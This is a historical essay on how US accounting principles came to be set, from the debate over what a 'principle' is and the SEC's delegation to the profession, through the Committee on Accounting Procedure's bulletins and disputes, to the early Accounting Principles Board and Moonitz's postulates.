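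Byrne distinguished principles from rules by asking whether they were "coercive", meaning that a business that ignored them would suffer in the long run. He cited a cotton company that failed in 1909, partly because it had not allowed enough for depreciation. By this test, charging the cost of a plant over its useful life was a principle, while FIFO and LIFO were rules because a business could do equally well with either.

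This test has problems, because companies fail for many reasons and one with poor accounts can survive for a long time. The first of Byrne's own eight sample principles was that accounting allocates historical costs and revenues to different periods, yet a company that kept its accounts at current prices instead would not obviously be heading for ruin.

May replied in December, in *Principles of Accounting* (1937). Storey quotes May's recollection that the committee had searched dictionaries before choosing the "perhaps rather magniloquent" word "principle" over the humbler "rule". The committee rejected a definition much like Byrne's and chose one from the Oxford dictionary, "a general law or rule adopted or professed as a guide to action".

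Byrne and May would have allowed much the same choice of methods. Both thought a company's choice of depreciation method mattered less than using it consistently. But they disagreed about what gives a principle its authority. Byrne's view implied that accountants could in theory settle a dispute by working out which rule followed from the underlying truths. The Institute tried something like this around 1960, when it commissioned research into accounting's basic postulates. May thought a principle has authority because people have adopted it, which means somebody has to decide which rules to adopt.

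The Institute took May's side and published his definition word for word in 1940, in Accounting Research Bulletin No. 7. Its terminology committee had prepared the bulletin, and the Committee on Accounting Procedure approved it in general without making it a formal pronouncement, according to the *Accounting Terminology Bulletins* (1953). May's definition let accountants write rules one at a time, without first agreeing on a theory. But it gave them little help in rejecting a poor method that many companies already used.

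## Why did the SEC leave accounting rules to the profession?

While accountants argued about what a principle was, the SEC already had the legal power to write the list of principles they lacked. It made little use of that power, and by the end of 1938 the Institute had taken on most of the work. The SEC's chief accountant said he did not have the staff to write accounting rules, which was probably true, but most of the commissioners did not want the job either.

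### The powers Congress granted

Section 19(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 let the Federal Trade Commission, which first ran the Act, prescribe the form and contents of the accounts that companies file when they offer new securities, and "the methods to be followed in the preparation of accounts". The SEC inherited this power in 1934, and Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act gave it a similar power over the regular reports of listed companies. The passage that Zeff quotes mentions methods for valuing assets, calculating depreciation and separating recurring income from the rest. On a plain reading, the SEC could have made every listed company use FIFO. But the section says that the Commission "may prescribe" these things, so Congress did not require the SEC to use its power.

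Congress left few clues about how it wanted the SEC to use this power. Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, searched the hearing record and found that accounting and auditing had received little attention. James Landis, a Harvard law professor, and two colleagues had drafted a bill over a few days in April 1933, based on the British Companies Act. One colleague, Benjamin Cohen, later recalled that the idea was to give the Commission power. Landis wrote in a March 1934 letter that the country should eventually move toward some uniformity in accounting, but that this would obviously take a long time.

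### Colonel Carter and the auditors

Congress did decide who would audit the companies. According to the SEC Historical Society, early drafts called for an audit only if the agency doubted a company's figures. Senators then considered using government auditors. Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, argued against this at a Senate hearing in 1933, saying that private accountants already knew their clients' businesses and could do the work faster and more cheaply. When Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the auditors, Carter replied that their conscience did.

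In the traditional story, Carter's testimony persuaded Congress to leave audits to the profession. SEC commissioner A. A. Sommer said in 1974 that only the profession's "earnest importunings" and its assurances that it could do the job had led Congress to drop the idea of federal auditors. *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech published by the PCAOB, today's audit regulator, calls Carter's exchange with Barkley "momentous".

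Historians have become more skeptical. Wiesen accepts that Carter influenced the committee, but thinks he had an easy task. The senators knew little about auditing, and Carter had to tell them twice that 85 percent of companies on the New York exchange already had independent audits. They had not worked out how government audits would operate, and the registration fees meant to fund them would have covered only very limited checks. Detzen's *A "New Deal" for the profession* cites a 2015 article by the accounting historian Michael Doron, with "The Colonel Carter Myth" in its title, for the view that the audit requirement was an afterthought that the drafters took from British company law.

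*Public Company Auditing Around Securities Exchange Act*, a study of several decades of annual reports, found that most public companies already had audits before the SEC required them, so the requirement changed less than it might seem.

The government had chosen private auditors, but the commissioners still had to decide who would write the accounting rules, since a private auditor can check accounts against either federal or private rules.

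### Wrong, but disclosed

According to Detzen, the SEC's commissioners disagreed about accounting from the start. Robert Healy had spent nearly six years investigating utility companies for the Federal Trade Commission, and Ferdinand Pecora had led the Senate's inquiry into the stock market. Both wanted the SEC to take an active part. Landis and George Mathews, a former utility regulator, generally preferred to let the profession regulate itself. The chairman, Joseph Kennedy, had no particular interest in the subject.

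In October 1934 the commissioners had to decide what to do about the Northern States Power Company's accounting for bond discount, a case Healy (1937) describes in *The Next Step in Accounting*. If a company sells a $1,000 bond for $950, the $50 discount is part of the cost of borrowing, and companies usually charge it against profit gradually over the life of the bond. Northern States did this until 1924. An affiliated company then appraised Northern States' property at what it would cost to build new, and Northern States raised the recorded value of its assets by about $15 million. It credited about $8 million of this to capital surplus and the rest to a reserve, then charged nearly all of its remaining bond discount to the new surplus.

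By the time the company registered with the SEC in August 1934, it had left about $5 million of borrowing costs off its income statements. It had actually paid these costs but charged them against a gain that existed only on paper. The second of the five principles that the stock exchange circulated in 1933 ruled out this use of capital surplus.

Northern States disclosed all of it. Its auditors explained the entries and their effect, and certified the accounts "subject to the foregoing comments", which they later changed to "except for the matters discussed". All the commissioners thought the accounting was wrong, but they voted three to two to let the registration go ahead. The majority believed that this disclosure satisfied the law and that it might be unfair to punish a company when the SEC had never issued any accounting rules. Healy was in the minority, which held that the earnings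 figures were in effect untrue and that the auditors had never clearly said whether the accounting was good or bad.

The majority had a reasonable point about fairness, but their point about disclosure is weaker because it relies on investors reading the auditors' comments and correcting the profits themselves. It also relies on auditors recognizing bad accounting, which they did not always do. When the Chesapeake Corporation charged $4.5 million of similar costs to a capital surplus it had created in much the same way, its auditors called this good accounting practice, though Healy believed that every commissioner disagreed.

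Pressure from the SEC did change some companies' accounts. Chesapeake switched to the SEC's recommended method within four months, and Northern States had gone far toward reversing its entries by January 1937. In another case, which Healy described with made-up figures, a company paid $400,000 for a property and recorded it at an appraised value of $1 million. The SEC threatened to block the registration, and the company went back to $400,000. But the SEC published nothing about this case, so other companies and their auditors could not learn from it. Healy later thought the Commission should have to publish such cases, perhaps without the names.

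### Healy's rules and Blough's warnings

The SEC could have written accounting rules itself, which would have met the objection that it was unfair to punish companies for breaking rules that did not exist. Healy argued for this in a December 1937 speech to the American Accounting Association, an organization of accounting professors. He wanted only "a few standards", based on what he believed most good accountants already accepted, especially those who were not "special pleaders for their more lucrative clients". One would stop companies from using appraisals of reproduction cost in their balance sheets. Others would cover bond discount and the uses of capital surplus. Healy thought accounting had lacked a body with the authority to set and maintain standards, and that the SEC was now that body.

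Carman Blough, who became the SEC's first chief accountant in December 1935, agreed that accounting needed standards but thought the profession should write them. In a 1937 speech that Detzen quotes, he said that going through hundreds of company filings had almost led him to conclude that accountants agreed on very little beyond double-entry bookkeeping. He told the profession that references to unwritten principles were not enough, and that the SEC would set principles itself only "as a last resort".

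According to the SEC Historical Society's *Disclosure or Correction?*, the commissioners kept voting three to two for disclosure while pressing Blough to develop rules. He convinced them that he lacked the staff and time to do the research for broad standards. Instead, in April 1937, the SEC began publishing opinions on particular problems as Accounting Series Releases. The SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) shows only three in the first year, including one on the independence of auditors. Blough said that people inside the Commission had criticized him "rather harshly" for not producing more, but he wanted to issue an opinion only when the arguments heavily favored it.

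Blough's shortage of staff was probably real, but it does not fully explain the SEC's restraint. Healy was asking for a short list rather than a code, and he mentioned in his speech that the SEC had already prescribed a uniform classification of accounts for utility holding companies under a 1935 law. So the agency could write detailed accounting rules, but most of the commissioners preferred not to do so for companies in general. Detzen links this preference to the drafters of the securities laws, who hoped to use private groups for public ends without building a large bureaucracy. The commissioners were also mostly lawyers and economists, and Landis had admitted in 1933 that accounting was a "heathenish mystery" to him.

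In 1936 Landis, by then chairman, complained that the SEC was arguing with accountants almost every day, and that accountants often seemed to put management ahead of investors. He told them they could still choose between more and less regulation. His successor, William O. Douglas, sided with Healy, but other commissioners outvoted Douglas on accounting, and he was soon busy with the stock exchange. Mathews thought it unwise to take guardianship of accounting away from the profession.

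### Accounting Series Release No. 4

On April 25, 1938, the still-divided Commission issued a two-sentence statement of policy, Accounting Series Release No. 4. It made the SEC's response depend on whether a company's method had "substantial authoritative support" and whether the SEC had already published a different view:

| Standing of the company's method | The SEC's response |
|---|---|
| No substantial authoritative support | Presume that the accounts are misleading or inaccurate, whatever the footnotes or the auditor disclose |
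| Substantial authoritative support, and no published SEC position against it | Accept disclosure, even if the SEC prefers another method |
| Substantial authoritative support, but a published SEC position against it | Require the company to correct the accounts |

The presumption applied only to material matters, meaning those large enough to be important to a reader. Published positions included the chief accountant's opinions as well as formal rules.

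In 1934, Northern States might have found respectable auditors, such as Chesapeake's, to support its treatment of bond discount. Disclosure would then have been enough even under the new policy, because the SEC had published nothing on the subject. By 1938, according to the SEC Historical Society, the first Accounting Series Release had dealt with this practice and told companies not to charge capital surplus with losses that belonged in income. A company that did the same thing in 1938 would have had to correct its accounts, however many auditors supported it.

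Both sides gained something from the policy. Healy's side had established that a footnote could not always excuse bad accounting, and the SEC could now rule out a method by publishing an opinion against it. The majority had avoided writing a code. Companies also got some warning of what the SEC would reject, which answered the earlier objection about fairness.

But the release did not define authoritative support, which might come from a textbook, a group of professors, the partners of a large audit firm or the habits of an industry. It also did not specify how much support was substantial, or what to do when two conflicting methods both had it. If authorities backed both FIFO and LIFO, and the SEC had published nothing against either, the firms in the earlier example could keep reporting profits of $1,000 and $600 from the same trade. So although the test could rule out methods that no authority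 would defend, it could not make companies' accounts comparable.

The 1938 release made an authority on accounting much more valuable, because companies in dispute with the SEC and their auditors now needed something to cite. The SEC Historical Society's *The Partnership is Encouraged* calls the release "a virtual invitation" to the profession. It adds that delegation solved the SEC's shortage of staff and money, and spared it the first round of criticism over unpopular standards. Avoiding criticism may have been a motive in 1938, but it could equally have been a benefit that officials noticed later.

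### Three bids for authority

The professors had acted first. Eric Kohler, who edited their journal, *The Accounting Review*, had accused practicing accountants of smugness and urged academics to take the lead. When the professors reorganized as the American Accounting Association in 1936, Mathews told its executive committee at the first meeting that the SEC needed an authoritative literature. That year the committee published "A Tentative Statement of Accounting Principles Affecting Corporate Reports".

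It made three main proposals:

- Companies should record assets at cost.
- The income statement should include all of a company's gains and losses.
- Companies should keep the capital that shareholders had paid in separate from the profits the business had earned.

Together, these rules would have prevented Northern States from writing up its property and required it to pass its bond discount through the income statement.

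Blough welcomed the statement, and the SEC's accounting staff often cited it with approval (Zeff 1999, *Evolution of the conceptual framework for business enterprises in the United States*). The Institute's *Journal of Accountancy* ignored it, and George O. May doubted that professors should be leading the profession. The professors also had no practical power over companies, because they did not sign the audit opinions.

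The second bid came from closer to the audit firms. In 1935 the Haskins & Sells Foundation, which shared its name with Carter's firm, commissioned a study from two accounting professors, Thomas Sanders and Henry Rand Hatfield, and a law professor, Underhill Moore. The Institute published their book, *A Statement of Accounting Principles*, in 1938. It was meant to give the SEC authoritative guidance on best practice, but Zeff describes it as largely a defense of accepted practice, and Detzen as a survey. An auditor can use a survey to check whether other companies use a method, but it is less useful for deciding whether they should. If common use counts as authority, almost any common method will pass the SEC's test.

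The Institute made the third bid. It had absorbed its rival, the American Society of Certified Public Accountants, in 1936, so a single body could now speak for the profession. It had a small committee on accounting procedure, which had existed in various forms since 1918 and rarely took firm positions. After Release No. 4, audit firms with many SEC-registered clients began discussing how to respond, and May proposed enlarging the committee. The Institute's council agreed in late 1938.

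The new Committee on Accounting Procedure had 22 members. The Institute's president chaired it, but May, the vice-chairman, ran its work. Sanders became research director, and Blough, who had left the SEC for the audit firm Arthur Andersen, joined as a member. William Werntz, who had succeeded Blough as the SEC's chief accountant, attended the first meeting.

The committee could publish its views without a vote of the Institute's members, but without that vote the views were not binding. Companies could use other methods, though they had to justify doing so. The committee had practical advantages over the professors because its members included partners of the firms that audited large companies and it had close ties to the SEC. It had no formal grant of authority, and the SEC did not officially endorse a private standard-setter until 1973, when it backed the FASB.

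One of the committee's first decisions was whether to write a comprehensive statement of accounting principles. Zeff reports that the members expected this to take about five years and feared that the SEC might lose patience and start making its own rules. They decided instead to issue bulletins on one problem at a time.

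## What did the Committee on Accounting Procedure achieve, and why was it replaced?

Blough (1967) recalls in *Development of Accounting Principles in the United States* that the committee's founding members said they planned to put out "the brush fires before they created a conflagration". Over the next two decades they and their successors published 51 bulletins and stopped several practices that companies had used to inflate their profits. But the members never agreed on whether different companies should use the same accounting methods, and many of their bulletins did little to help investors compare companies.

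### How the committee worked

The committee usually had 21 members, all certified public accountants (CPAs) and all unpaid. Every major audit firm had a seat, and two to four members were academics. Nobody from industry sat on it. Zeff (2001) explains in *The Work of the Special Committee on Research Program* that the Institute's leaders believed CPAs who took jobs in companies had "left the profession".

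A group of the larger audit firms split the cost of the first few years equally. Sanders, the first research director, gave the committee half his time. Blough took over as full-time director in 1944, but his small staff also worked for many other Institute committees.

A bulletin needed a two-thirds majority, so eight of the 21 members could block one. The committee sent its drafts to the SEC's chief accountant and usually won his agreement. According to Blough, the committee dropped at least one subject because of the chief accountant's arguments and issued a few bulletins despite the SEC's objections.

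The bulletins were not binding. Their authority rested on "general acceptability", and anyone who departed from them had to justify the departure. A private company borrowing from its local bank had to convince only its own auditor, but a company that filed accounts with the SEC also had to satisfy the SEC's staff, who tended to enforce the bulletins as evidence of the "substantial authoritative support" that Release No. 4 required.

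The committee began its work during the McKesson & Robbins scandal. In December 1938 investigators found that Price, Waterhouse had for years accepted fake inventory and customer debts in the drug company's accounts. This was an auditing failure, and no rule on how to value inventory would have exposed goods that did not exist. But *I Ask the Profession to Stand Still* (Doron 2011) shows that smaller accounting firms used the scandal to complain that six or seven large firms dominated the Institute and interpreted its principles too leniently. The large firms were also paying for the new committee.

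### What the bulletins stopped

The committee's Bulletin No. 1, issued in September 1939, reprinted six rules that the Institute's members had approved in 1934. Five came from the talks with the stock exchange. The sixth dealt with a trick that promoters used when they sold property to a new company. If a company issued shares with a face value of $1 million for a mine, and the sellers handed back $400,000 of the shares by prior agreement, the company could no longer record the mine at a cost of $1 million or treat the money from reselling the returned shares as surplus.

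The SEC's chief accountant, King, said in 1951 that his staff seldom, if ever, found companies breaking these six rules. His staff read thousands of filings, so this is good evidence that companies followed the rules, but much of the credit belongs to May's earlier committee and the exchange. The Institute never asked its members to vote on any of the later bulletins.

The new committee added a rule of its own on companies that dealt in their own shares. A company that buys back a share for $8 and resells it for $12 has raised $4 from its shareholders, but it hasn't earned anything by doing business. The committee said such gains should not go into income or earned surplus. It allowed an exception for trivial amounts, unless they added up to a substantial sum.

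In Bulletin No. 5, issued in April 1940, the committee told companies that had written up their assets to charge depreciation on the higher value against income. Suppose a company raised the recorded value of a building with 20 years of use left from $5 million to $7 million, which made depreciation $350,000 a year. Accountants had let such companies charge only $250,000 of that against income, the depreciation on the original cost, and charge the other $100,000 to the surplus that the write-up had created. The company could then show lenders the higher value without reporting the higher expense to shareholders. The SEC was already refusing to accept most write-ups, so it is hard to know how much the bulletin added.

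The committee also acted on reserves that some companies had built up during the war to smooth profits. Storey thinks the public criticism of these reserves was probably justified. In 1947 the committee told companies to keep general reserves out of net income, both when they set money aside and when they released it. The professors' survey that the Institute published in 1938 had accepted reserves for evening out maintenance costs if companies disclosed them, so the committee had clearly become stricter.

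Most bulletins were less firm. After the first three, the committee issued 37 more by 1951, and King thought at most a third of those were unequivocal. He complained about phrases such as "it may be desirable" and "might well be adopted". Bulletin No. 2, on what to do with leftover bond discount when a company refinances its debt, is a good example. The committee considered three methods. It rejected one, called another permissible but open to objection, and leaned toward the third, but not strongly enough to want auditors to object when a company used something else.

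Blough gave several reasons for this vagueness. Sometimes the members had to compromise to reach a two-thirds majority. Sometimes they all wanted to go further but thought the time wasn't right, or feared that companies would reject a whole bulletin if it condemned a popular method. He believed that companies usually followed the clear bulletins almost immediately. Blough had run the committee's research for 15 years, so he was not a neutral judge. But if he was right, the committee could have changed accounting practice more than it tried to.

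### Which losses count?

The committee and the SEC disagreed over whether income should include losses like the $400,000 factory closure in the earlier example. The company reports income of $600,000 under the "all-inclusive" approach, which counts the loss, and $1 million under the "current operating performance" approach, which leaves it out.

Supporters of the all-inclusive approach argued that the other approach let managers decide which items were unusual, and that managers were likely to find more unusual losses than gains. They also argued that if every item went through income, a company's reported profits over ten years would add up to what it really made. Supporters of the other approach replied that investors use this year's income to judge what a business can normally earn. A company closes a factory once, so a figure of $600,000 would make its ordinary business look worse than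 it was.

The Institute had been moving away from the all-inclusive approach for some time. King noted that the 1929 version of the Federal Reserve's booklet called for including unusual profits and losses in the income statement, while the Institute's 1936 revision stated a preference only about minor adjustments from earlier years. The professors' 1936 statement proposed, as a compromise, an all-inclusive income statement with ordinary items in the first part and everything else in the second.

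In Bulletin No. 32, issued in December 1947, the committee presumed that all items belong in income, but told companies to leave out large, unusual items if including them might mislead readers about the year's earnings. King responded that the SEC's staff would object to accounts that seemed misleading, even if they followed the bulletin. This badly undercut the committee, because its bulletins got most of their force from the SEC.

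The two sides reached a truce when the SEC revised its main accounting regulation in December 1950. The agency had sent its formal proposal to about 3,000 people and received about 175 comments. Under the revised rules, a company could leave the factory loss out of net income but had to show it at the bottom of the income statement. A careful reader would see both $1 million and $600,000, but one who looked only for "net income" would still find $1 million.

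### Inflation

Prices rose quickly after the war, and depreciation based on original cost began to look too low. Suppose a company buys a machine for $1,200 and depreciates it by $300 a year for four years. If a new machine then costs $2,000, the company will be $800 short if it has paid out all its reported profits. Financial journalists called profits overstated in this way "phantom profits". According to an October 1947 *New York Times* article cited by King, more than a third of industry's reported profits existed only on the books.

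In Bulletin No. 33 in 1947, and again in a letter the next year, the committee opposed any departure from original cost in the main financial statements. It argued, reasonably, that income figures would become less useful if some companies based depreciation on current values while others kept to cost. This argument relied on comparability, yet earlier in 1947 the committee had accepted FIFO, LIFO and average cost for inventories. It could also have kept income figures comparable by requiring every company to adjust for inflation in the same way.

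Part of the responsibility lies with the SEC, which since Healy's time had opposed letting companies raise the recorded value of their assets. In 1950, at the committee's suggestion, Blough and the SEC's chief accountant agreed on conditions for allowing such increases, but the committee and the Commission both rejected their proposal. Later in the decade Garrett Burns, the committee's member from Arthur Andersen, pushed for a bulletin that would allow them. According to Zeff, he gave up after the chief accountant signaled disapproval.

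A solution would have been hard to find even without the SEC's opposition. In 1948 the Institute and the Rockefeller Foundation started funding a study group on the meaning of business income. After almost three years, King reported, its members still could not agree on whether companies should keep basing their accounts on cost.

### Three disagreements between the firms

Zeff found three basic disagreements that kept the committee from settling difficult questions. The first was between supporters of uniformity, chiefly Arthur Andersen, and defenders of flexibility, led by Price Waterhouse and Haskins & Sells. Andersen had many regulated utilities as clients, which may have made uniform rules seem more normal to its partners.

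The argument over uniformity came into the open in early 1958, when the Institute was considering how to reform the committee. Weldon Powell of Haskins & Sells, who led the review, sent its members a questionnaire. Powell thought uniformity was "desirable but not essential", because businesses differ, there is often more than one right way to account for something, and companies should be free to experiment. Dudley Browne, the comptroller of Lockheed Aircraft, went further and called uniformity "a device designed to reduce accounting from a profession to a clerical process".

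Powell also asked whether uniformity between companies mattered more than consistency within each one. Blough answered, "These are not alternatives." He thought a company's own trend was often more useful than a comparison with other companies, but he did not see this as a reason to give up on comparability.

At the group's first meeting, in March 1958, members discussed a disputed method of accounting for taxes. Leonard Spacek, Arthur Andersen's managing partner, said there was only one right answer. Powell and Paul Grady, of Price Waterhouse, said an auditor could give a clean opinion on a company's accounts with or without the method. Andrew Barr, by then the SEC's chief accountant, said an auditor could not give a clean opinion in both cases.

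Barr and Spacek had the stronger argument if the two companies' circumstances were the same. The best argument for flexibility is that circumstances often differ, but this doesn't explain why management should choose the method. In a few bulletins, including one on long leases, the committee set out criteria for distinguishing transactions that looked alike but weren't. Each company then had to use the method that fitted its facts. This approach could have given both sides much of what they wanted, but it required the committee's members to agree on which facts mattered.

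The second disagreement was about whether the committee should lead practice or record it. Andersen wanted it to force companies to give up poor methods, however common they were. Price Waterhouse and Haskins & Sells did not think it had the authority to do so. Powell believed the Institute had to rely on persuasion because it could not impose principles "by fiat". The committee indeed had no way to punish a company that ignored it, but the SEC did, and the SEC's chief accountants had been asking the committee for years to reduce the number of accepted methods.

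The third disagreement, between historical cost and current values, divided people within firms as well. Andersen was the leading advocate of adjusting accounts for inflation or using current values, although Paul Knight, its representative on the committee until 1953, had voted for Bulletin No. 33. At Price Waterhouse, May and Grady came to favor adjustments for the general price level, while John Inglis, the firm's representative on the committee in the late 1940s, preferred unadjusted cost. The great advantage of cost is that an auditor can check it against an invoice, and the write-ups of the 1920s had shown how badly companies could abuse appraisals. But after a period of inflation, an accurate record of old prices may be little help in judging whether a company is earning enough to replace its equipment.

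### Spacek's accusations

Leading accountants did not normally criticize the Institute in public. In 1956 Spacek began saying in speeches that companies' accounts were misleading because they rested on "antiquated accounting principles". In January 1957 he accused the committee of giving in to industry on an important principle without public discussion. He also questioned the motives of another Institute committee, which had been looking into railroad accounting. Newspapers reported his charges, and his criticism of the railroads' accounts led to a congressional hearing.

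The Institute appointed a special committee to investigate. The committee reported on April 17, 1957, about six weeks after its appointment, and found that the Institute's committees had not yielded to improper influence. Spacek objected to its methods and reasoning. The Institute's leaders then asked its governing council to expel him. That attempt failed, as did an apparent attempt to act against him through the Illinois accountants' society. Spacek threatened to take his whole firm out of the Institute. Zeff relies on Spacek's later recollections for this part, so the Institute's leaders might have told it differently.

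The finding deserves some weight, but the Institute was investigating itself and did so quickly. The finding also depends on what counts as improper. According to a confidential memorandum by one of those present, Powell, who had sat on the Committee on Accounting Procedure since 1954, told the March 1958 meeting that he would not support a bulletin that changed accounting procedures unless he knew his clients favored the change. He said this openly to colleagues, some of whom were surprised, and he seems to have regarded clients' acceptance as a sensible condition for any new rule. A committee with members who thought this way could give industry much of what it wanted without anyone applying improper pressure.

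In August 1957 Spacek proposed that the Institute set up an accounting court. He complained that the bulletins did not give enough of the reasoning behind their conclusions and that nobody had a satisfactory way to challenge an accepted principle. The court would hear each side of a case and publish its decision and reasons for companies, teachers and the government to see. He wanted it to judge principles by agreed objectives, including fairness to shareholders, managers, workers and consumers.

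Perry Mason, Blough's assistant, doubted that anyone could determine whether a principle was fair to all of these groups. A depreciation charge that protects shareholders may also give managers a reason to refuse a pay rise. Blough later criticized the related idea of a federal accounting court, and most of his objections also apply to Spacek's version. A court could act only after a dispute arose, its procedures would probably be slow, and each ruling would depend on the facts of one case, so companies might need many rulings before they had much guidance. But Spacek's complaint about missing reasons was hard to dismiss. Barr and Grady, who disagreed with each other about uniformity, both made the same complaint in their answers to Powell's questionnaire.

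### The case for a new body

In October 1957 the Institute's new president, Alvin Jennings, proposed a permanent research organization to examine the basic assumptions of accounting. He thought the committee had sometimes acted too quickly under pressure and then found it hard to reverse itself. The Institute set up Powell's group that December to consider the idea, and Jennings persuaded Spacek to join, hoping to make constructive use of his criticism.

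Powell asked Blough to describe the committee's record. In a memo of February 7, 1958, Blough listed four criticisms that others had made and gave his opinion of each:

1. The committee was too slow. Blough's staff had too many other committees to serve, and 21 members was a large number. But a smaller committee would have fewer members from small firms, and he doubted that ordinary accountants would accept rules from a handful of large-firm partners.
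2. The quality of its members had declined. Some felt they had to ask their firms for instructions before taking a position, so partners who had not heard the committee's discussions tended to make the decisions.
3. Clients had too much influence. Blough had seen members defend methods that important clients used, but he usually could not say that this wasn't their honest opinion. He thought members very seldom defended a method just to please a client.
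4. Too many members were reactionary. Blough replied that anyone with enough experience to serve had reached an age when it was natural to be careful about new ideas.

Blough thought the greatest objection to the committee might come from the many CPAs who disliked any rule that stopped them from using the method they considered appropriate. This would help explain why critics could call the committee both too timid and too intrusive.

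The Institute had other reasons to act. Controllers, who ran companies' accounting departments, complained that the committee did not consult them enough, while Jennings blamed industry for not accepting its share of the work. The professors' association, which had revised its statement of principles several times, was also gaining influence. Even William Werntz, who chaired the committee, praised the association's integrated 1957 statement and contrasted it with his committee's habit of taking up certain topics as the occasion arose.

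Zeff suggests that the most compelling reason for replacing the committee was its persistent unwillingness to make difficult choices. The hedged bulletins and the unresolved arguments between the firms support him. The committee's handling of inflation is weaker evidence, because the SEC would probably have blocked a bolder committee. In September 1958 Powell's group recommended replacing the committee with an Accounting Principles Board backed by a larger research staff, and the Institute agreed.

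### The power companies go to court

Before it closed, the committee made one difficult choice about taxes. Since 1954, federal law had let companies deduct more depreciation in the early years of an asset's life and less later. Suppose a company depreciates a $1,200 machine by $300 a year in its published accounts but deducts $600 on its first tax return. At a 50 percent tax rate, the extra $300 deduction saves it $150 in tax that year. It pays the $150 back over the next three years, when it has only $600 left to deduct for tax but charges another $900 in its accounts.

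The company can report the first year's saving as extra profit, or it can use deferred tax accounting, charging the $150 as an expense now and carrying it on the balance sheet until the tax falls due. In 1954 the committee said in Bulletin No. 44 that companies in this position did not have to use deferred tax accounting. Arthur Andersen campaigned against the bulletin, and in July 1958 the committee revised it to require the method. Powell and the Price Waterhouse member stated their disagreement in the published bulletin, but two large firms could not block a bulletin without support from other members.

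The next dispute was about where the $150 belonged on the balance sheet. Gadsby (1959), then the SEC's chairman, set out both sides in *Public Utility Financing and the Securities and Exchange Commission*. Some people saw the amount as similar to a debt, because the company had only postponed the tax. Others said the company did not yet owe the money to anyone, so it belonged to the shareholders, and the company could show it as a restricted part of surplus.

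Electric and gas companies cared about this because regulators and analysts watched how much they borrowed relative to their equity. For example, if a regulator limits debt to 60 percent of debt and equity combined, a company with $36 million of equity can borrow $54 million. If it can also count $4 million of deferred tax as equity, it can borrow $60 million. The companies argued that customers benefited too, because interest on debt was tax-deductible. Gadsby reported that electric and gas companies had accumulated about $793 million of deferred tax credits by the end of 1957, and that electric companies had put $403 million of this in restricted surplus.

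The committee prepared a letter telling the Institute's members that the credit did not belong in shareholders' equity. Three utilities, Appalachian Power, Ohio Power and Indiana & Michigan Electric, sued to stop the letter. The court issued an *Order to Show Cause* (1959) on April 15. The companies named Werntz and Blough as defendants along with the Institute, as the title of the AICPA's *Memorandum on Behalf of Appellees in Opposition to Appellants' Motion for Injunction* (1959) shows. According to District Judge Levet, the companies wanted the court to block the opinion unless the Institute first waited 60 days and met certain other conditions.

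It was a modest request from an industry that had no seat on the committee. It also shows how much a nonbinding opinion could matter in practice, particularly as the SEC had announced in December 1958 that it intended to presume accounts misleading if they counted the credit as equity. The district court refused the injunction, and the appeals court upheld that decision. The Institute issued its *Letter to Members* (1959), and on November 9 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Appalachian Power Co. v. American Institute of Certified Public Accountants* (1959). The committee had already ended its work on August 31. The SEC adopted its position in *Accounting Series Release No. 085* (1960), which told companies to keep the credit out of shareholders' equity.

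## Why did the plan to derive rules from first principles fail?

The Institute created the Accounting Principles Board in 1959, hoping that accountants would agree on particular rules more easily once they had agreed on the basic assumptions behind them. Within three years the Board's researchers had written down a set of assumptions and drawn principles from them. The Board adopted neither and dealt mostly with one problem at a time, as the old committee had done. The plan's designers had never settled whether its assumptions should describe existing accounting or change it.

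### Four levels

Alvin Jennings, whose speech in October 1957 started the process, saw the development of accounting principles as "pure research". He wanted a small full-time staff, paid for by industry and the profession together. Under his plan, the Institute's governing council would vote on the staff's ideas, and any statement that won two-thirds of the votes would bind every member. Zeff shows that Weldon Powell's committee, which considered the proposal in 1958, dropped much of this. Five of its members thought a council vote was unworkable. The committee decided that the profession alone should pay for the research, and that very few statements should become binding.

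It kept the idea of starting from basics. Its September 1958 report, quoted by Wheat, Biegler and colleagues (1972), in *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards*, divided the work into four levels:

1. Postulates, a few basic assumptions about business and its environment.
2. Principles, a fairly broad set of statements based on the postulates.
3. Rules for applying the principles to specific situations.
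4. Research, which would come before the Board's decisions.

Suppose two accountants disagree about whether a firm should use FIFO or LIFO. They could turn to the more general question of whether profit should include the money the firm needs to restock. If they disagreed about that too, they could ask a still more general question about what they were assuming about the firm's future. The plan would work if they eventually reached something they both accepted, and if it was specific enough to determine which rule to use.

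Powell and Price Waterhouse's Paul Grady had studied at the University of Illinois under A. C. Littleton, who derived accounting theory from regularities in practice. Leonard Spacek wanted to start from "objective standards" and deduce what companies ought to do. The committee's minutes do not make clear which kind of postulate it wanted, and Zeff thinks the question probably never came up. This vagueness may have helped the committee produce a unanimous report, but it left the researchers to guess what the Board would accept.

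### The Board

The Board began work in September 1959 with Powell as chairman and 18 members, all of them CPAs. The Institute raised the number to 21 the next year and cut it back to 18 in the mid-1960s. Members served part-time and without pay. At the start of 1972, 14 of them were in public practice, two were academics, one worked in industry and one was a financial analyst.

The Board needed a two-thirds majority to issue a pronouncement, because Powell's committee had rejected a proposal for a simple majority. Seven of its 18 members could therefore block one. The eight largest audit firms usually had a seat each, so together they could block any proposal they all disliked.

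The Institute's leaders at first wanted these firms to send their managing partners rather than their technical experts. They hoped this would give the Board prestige and speed up its decisions, because members of the old committee had often gone back to their firms for instructions. George O. May objected that the Board would work better if its members were "sources rather than channels of opinion". Spacek and the head of Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co. refused to serve, but both joined in 1960. The Board met for only two days that year.

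### Fourteen postulates

Maurice Moonitz, an accounting professor at Berkeley, became the Institute's director of accounting research in 1960 and took on the first study himself. In *The Basic Postulates of Accounting*, Moonitz (1961) argued that researchers could not find postulates just by observing accountants. Announcing a chemical law does not change how elements combine, but when a researcher announces a "law" of how accountants behave, some accountants will read it and change what they do. Moonitz concluded that accounting theory had to rely heavily on deduction about what "ought" to be the case.

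He listed 14 postulates: five about the economic environment, four about accounting and five that he called imperatives. Many were hard to dispute but did little to resolve disagreements about accounting methods. One was that accounting data are based on prices from past, present or future exchanges. A company could satisfy it by valuing unsold goods at their original cost, their current replacement cost or their expected selling price. Spacek, who advised on the study, complained that most of the postulates were "self-evident observations".

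The postulate that "accounting reports should be based on a stable measuring unit" was more demanding. Companies routinely added the dollars spent on a building in 1940 to the dollars spent on a machine in 1960, although a dollar bought much less in 1960. To follow the postulate, accountants would have to adjust for inflation or find another unit.

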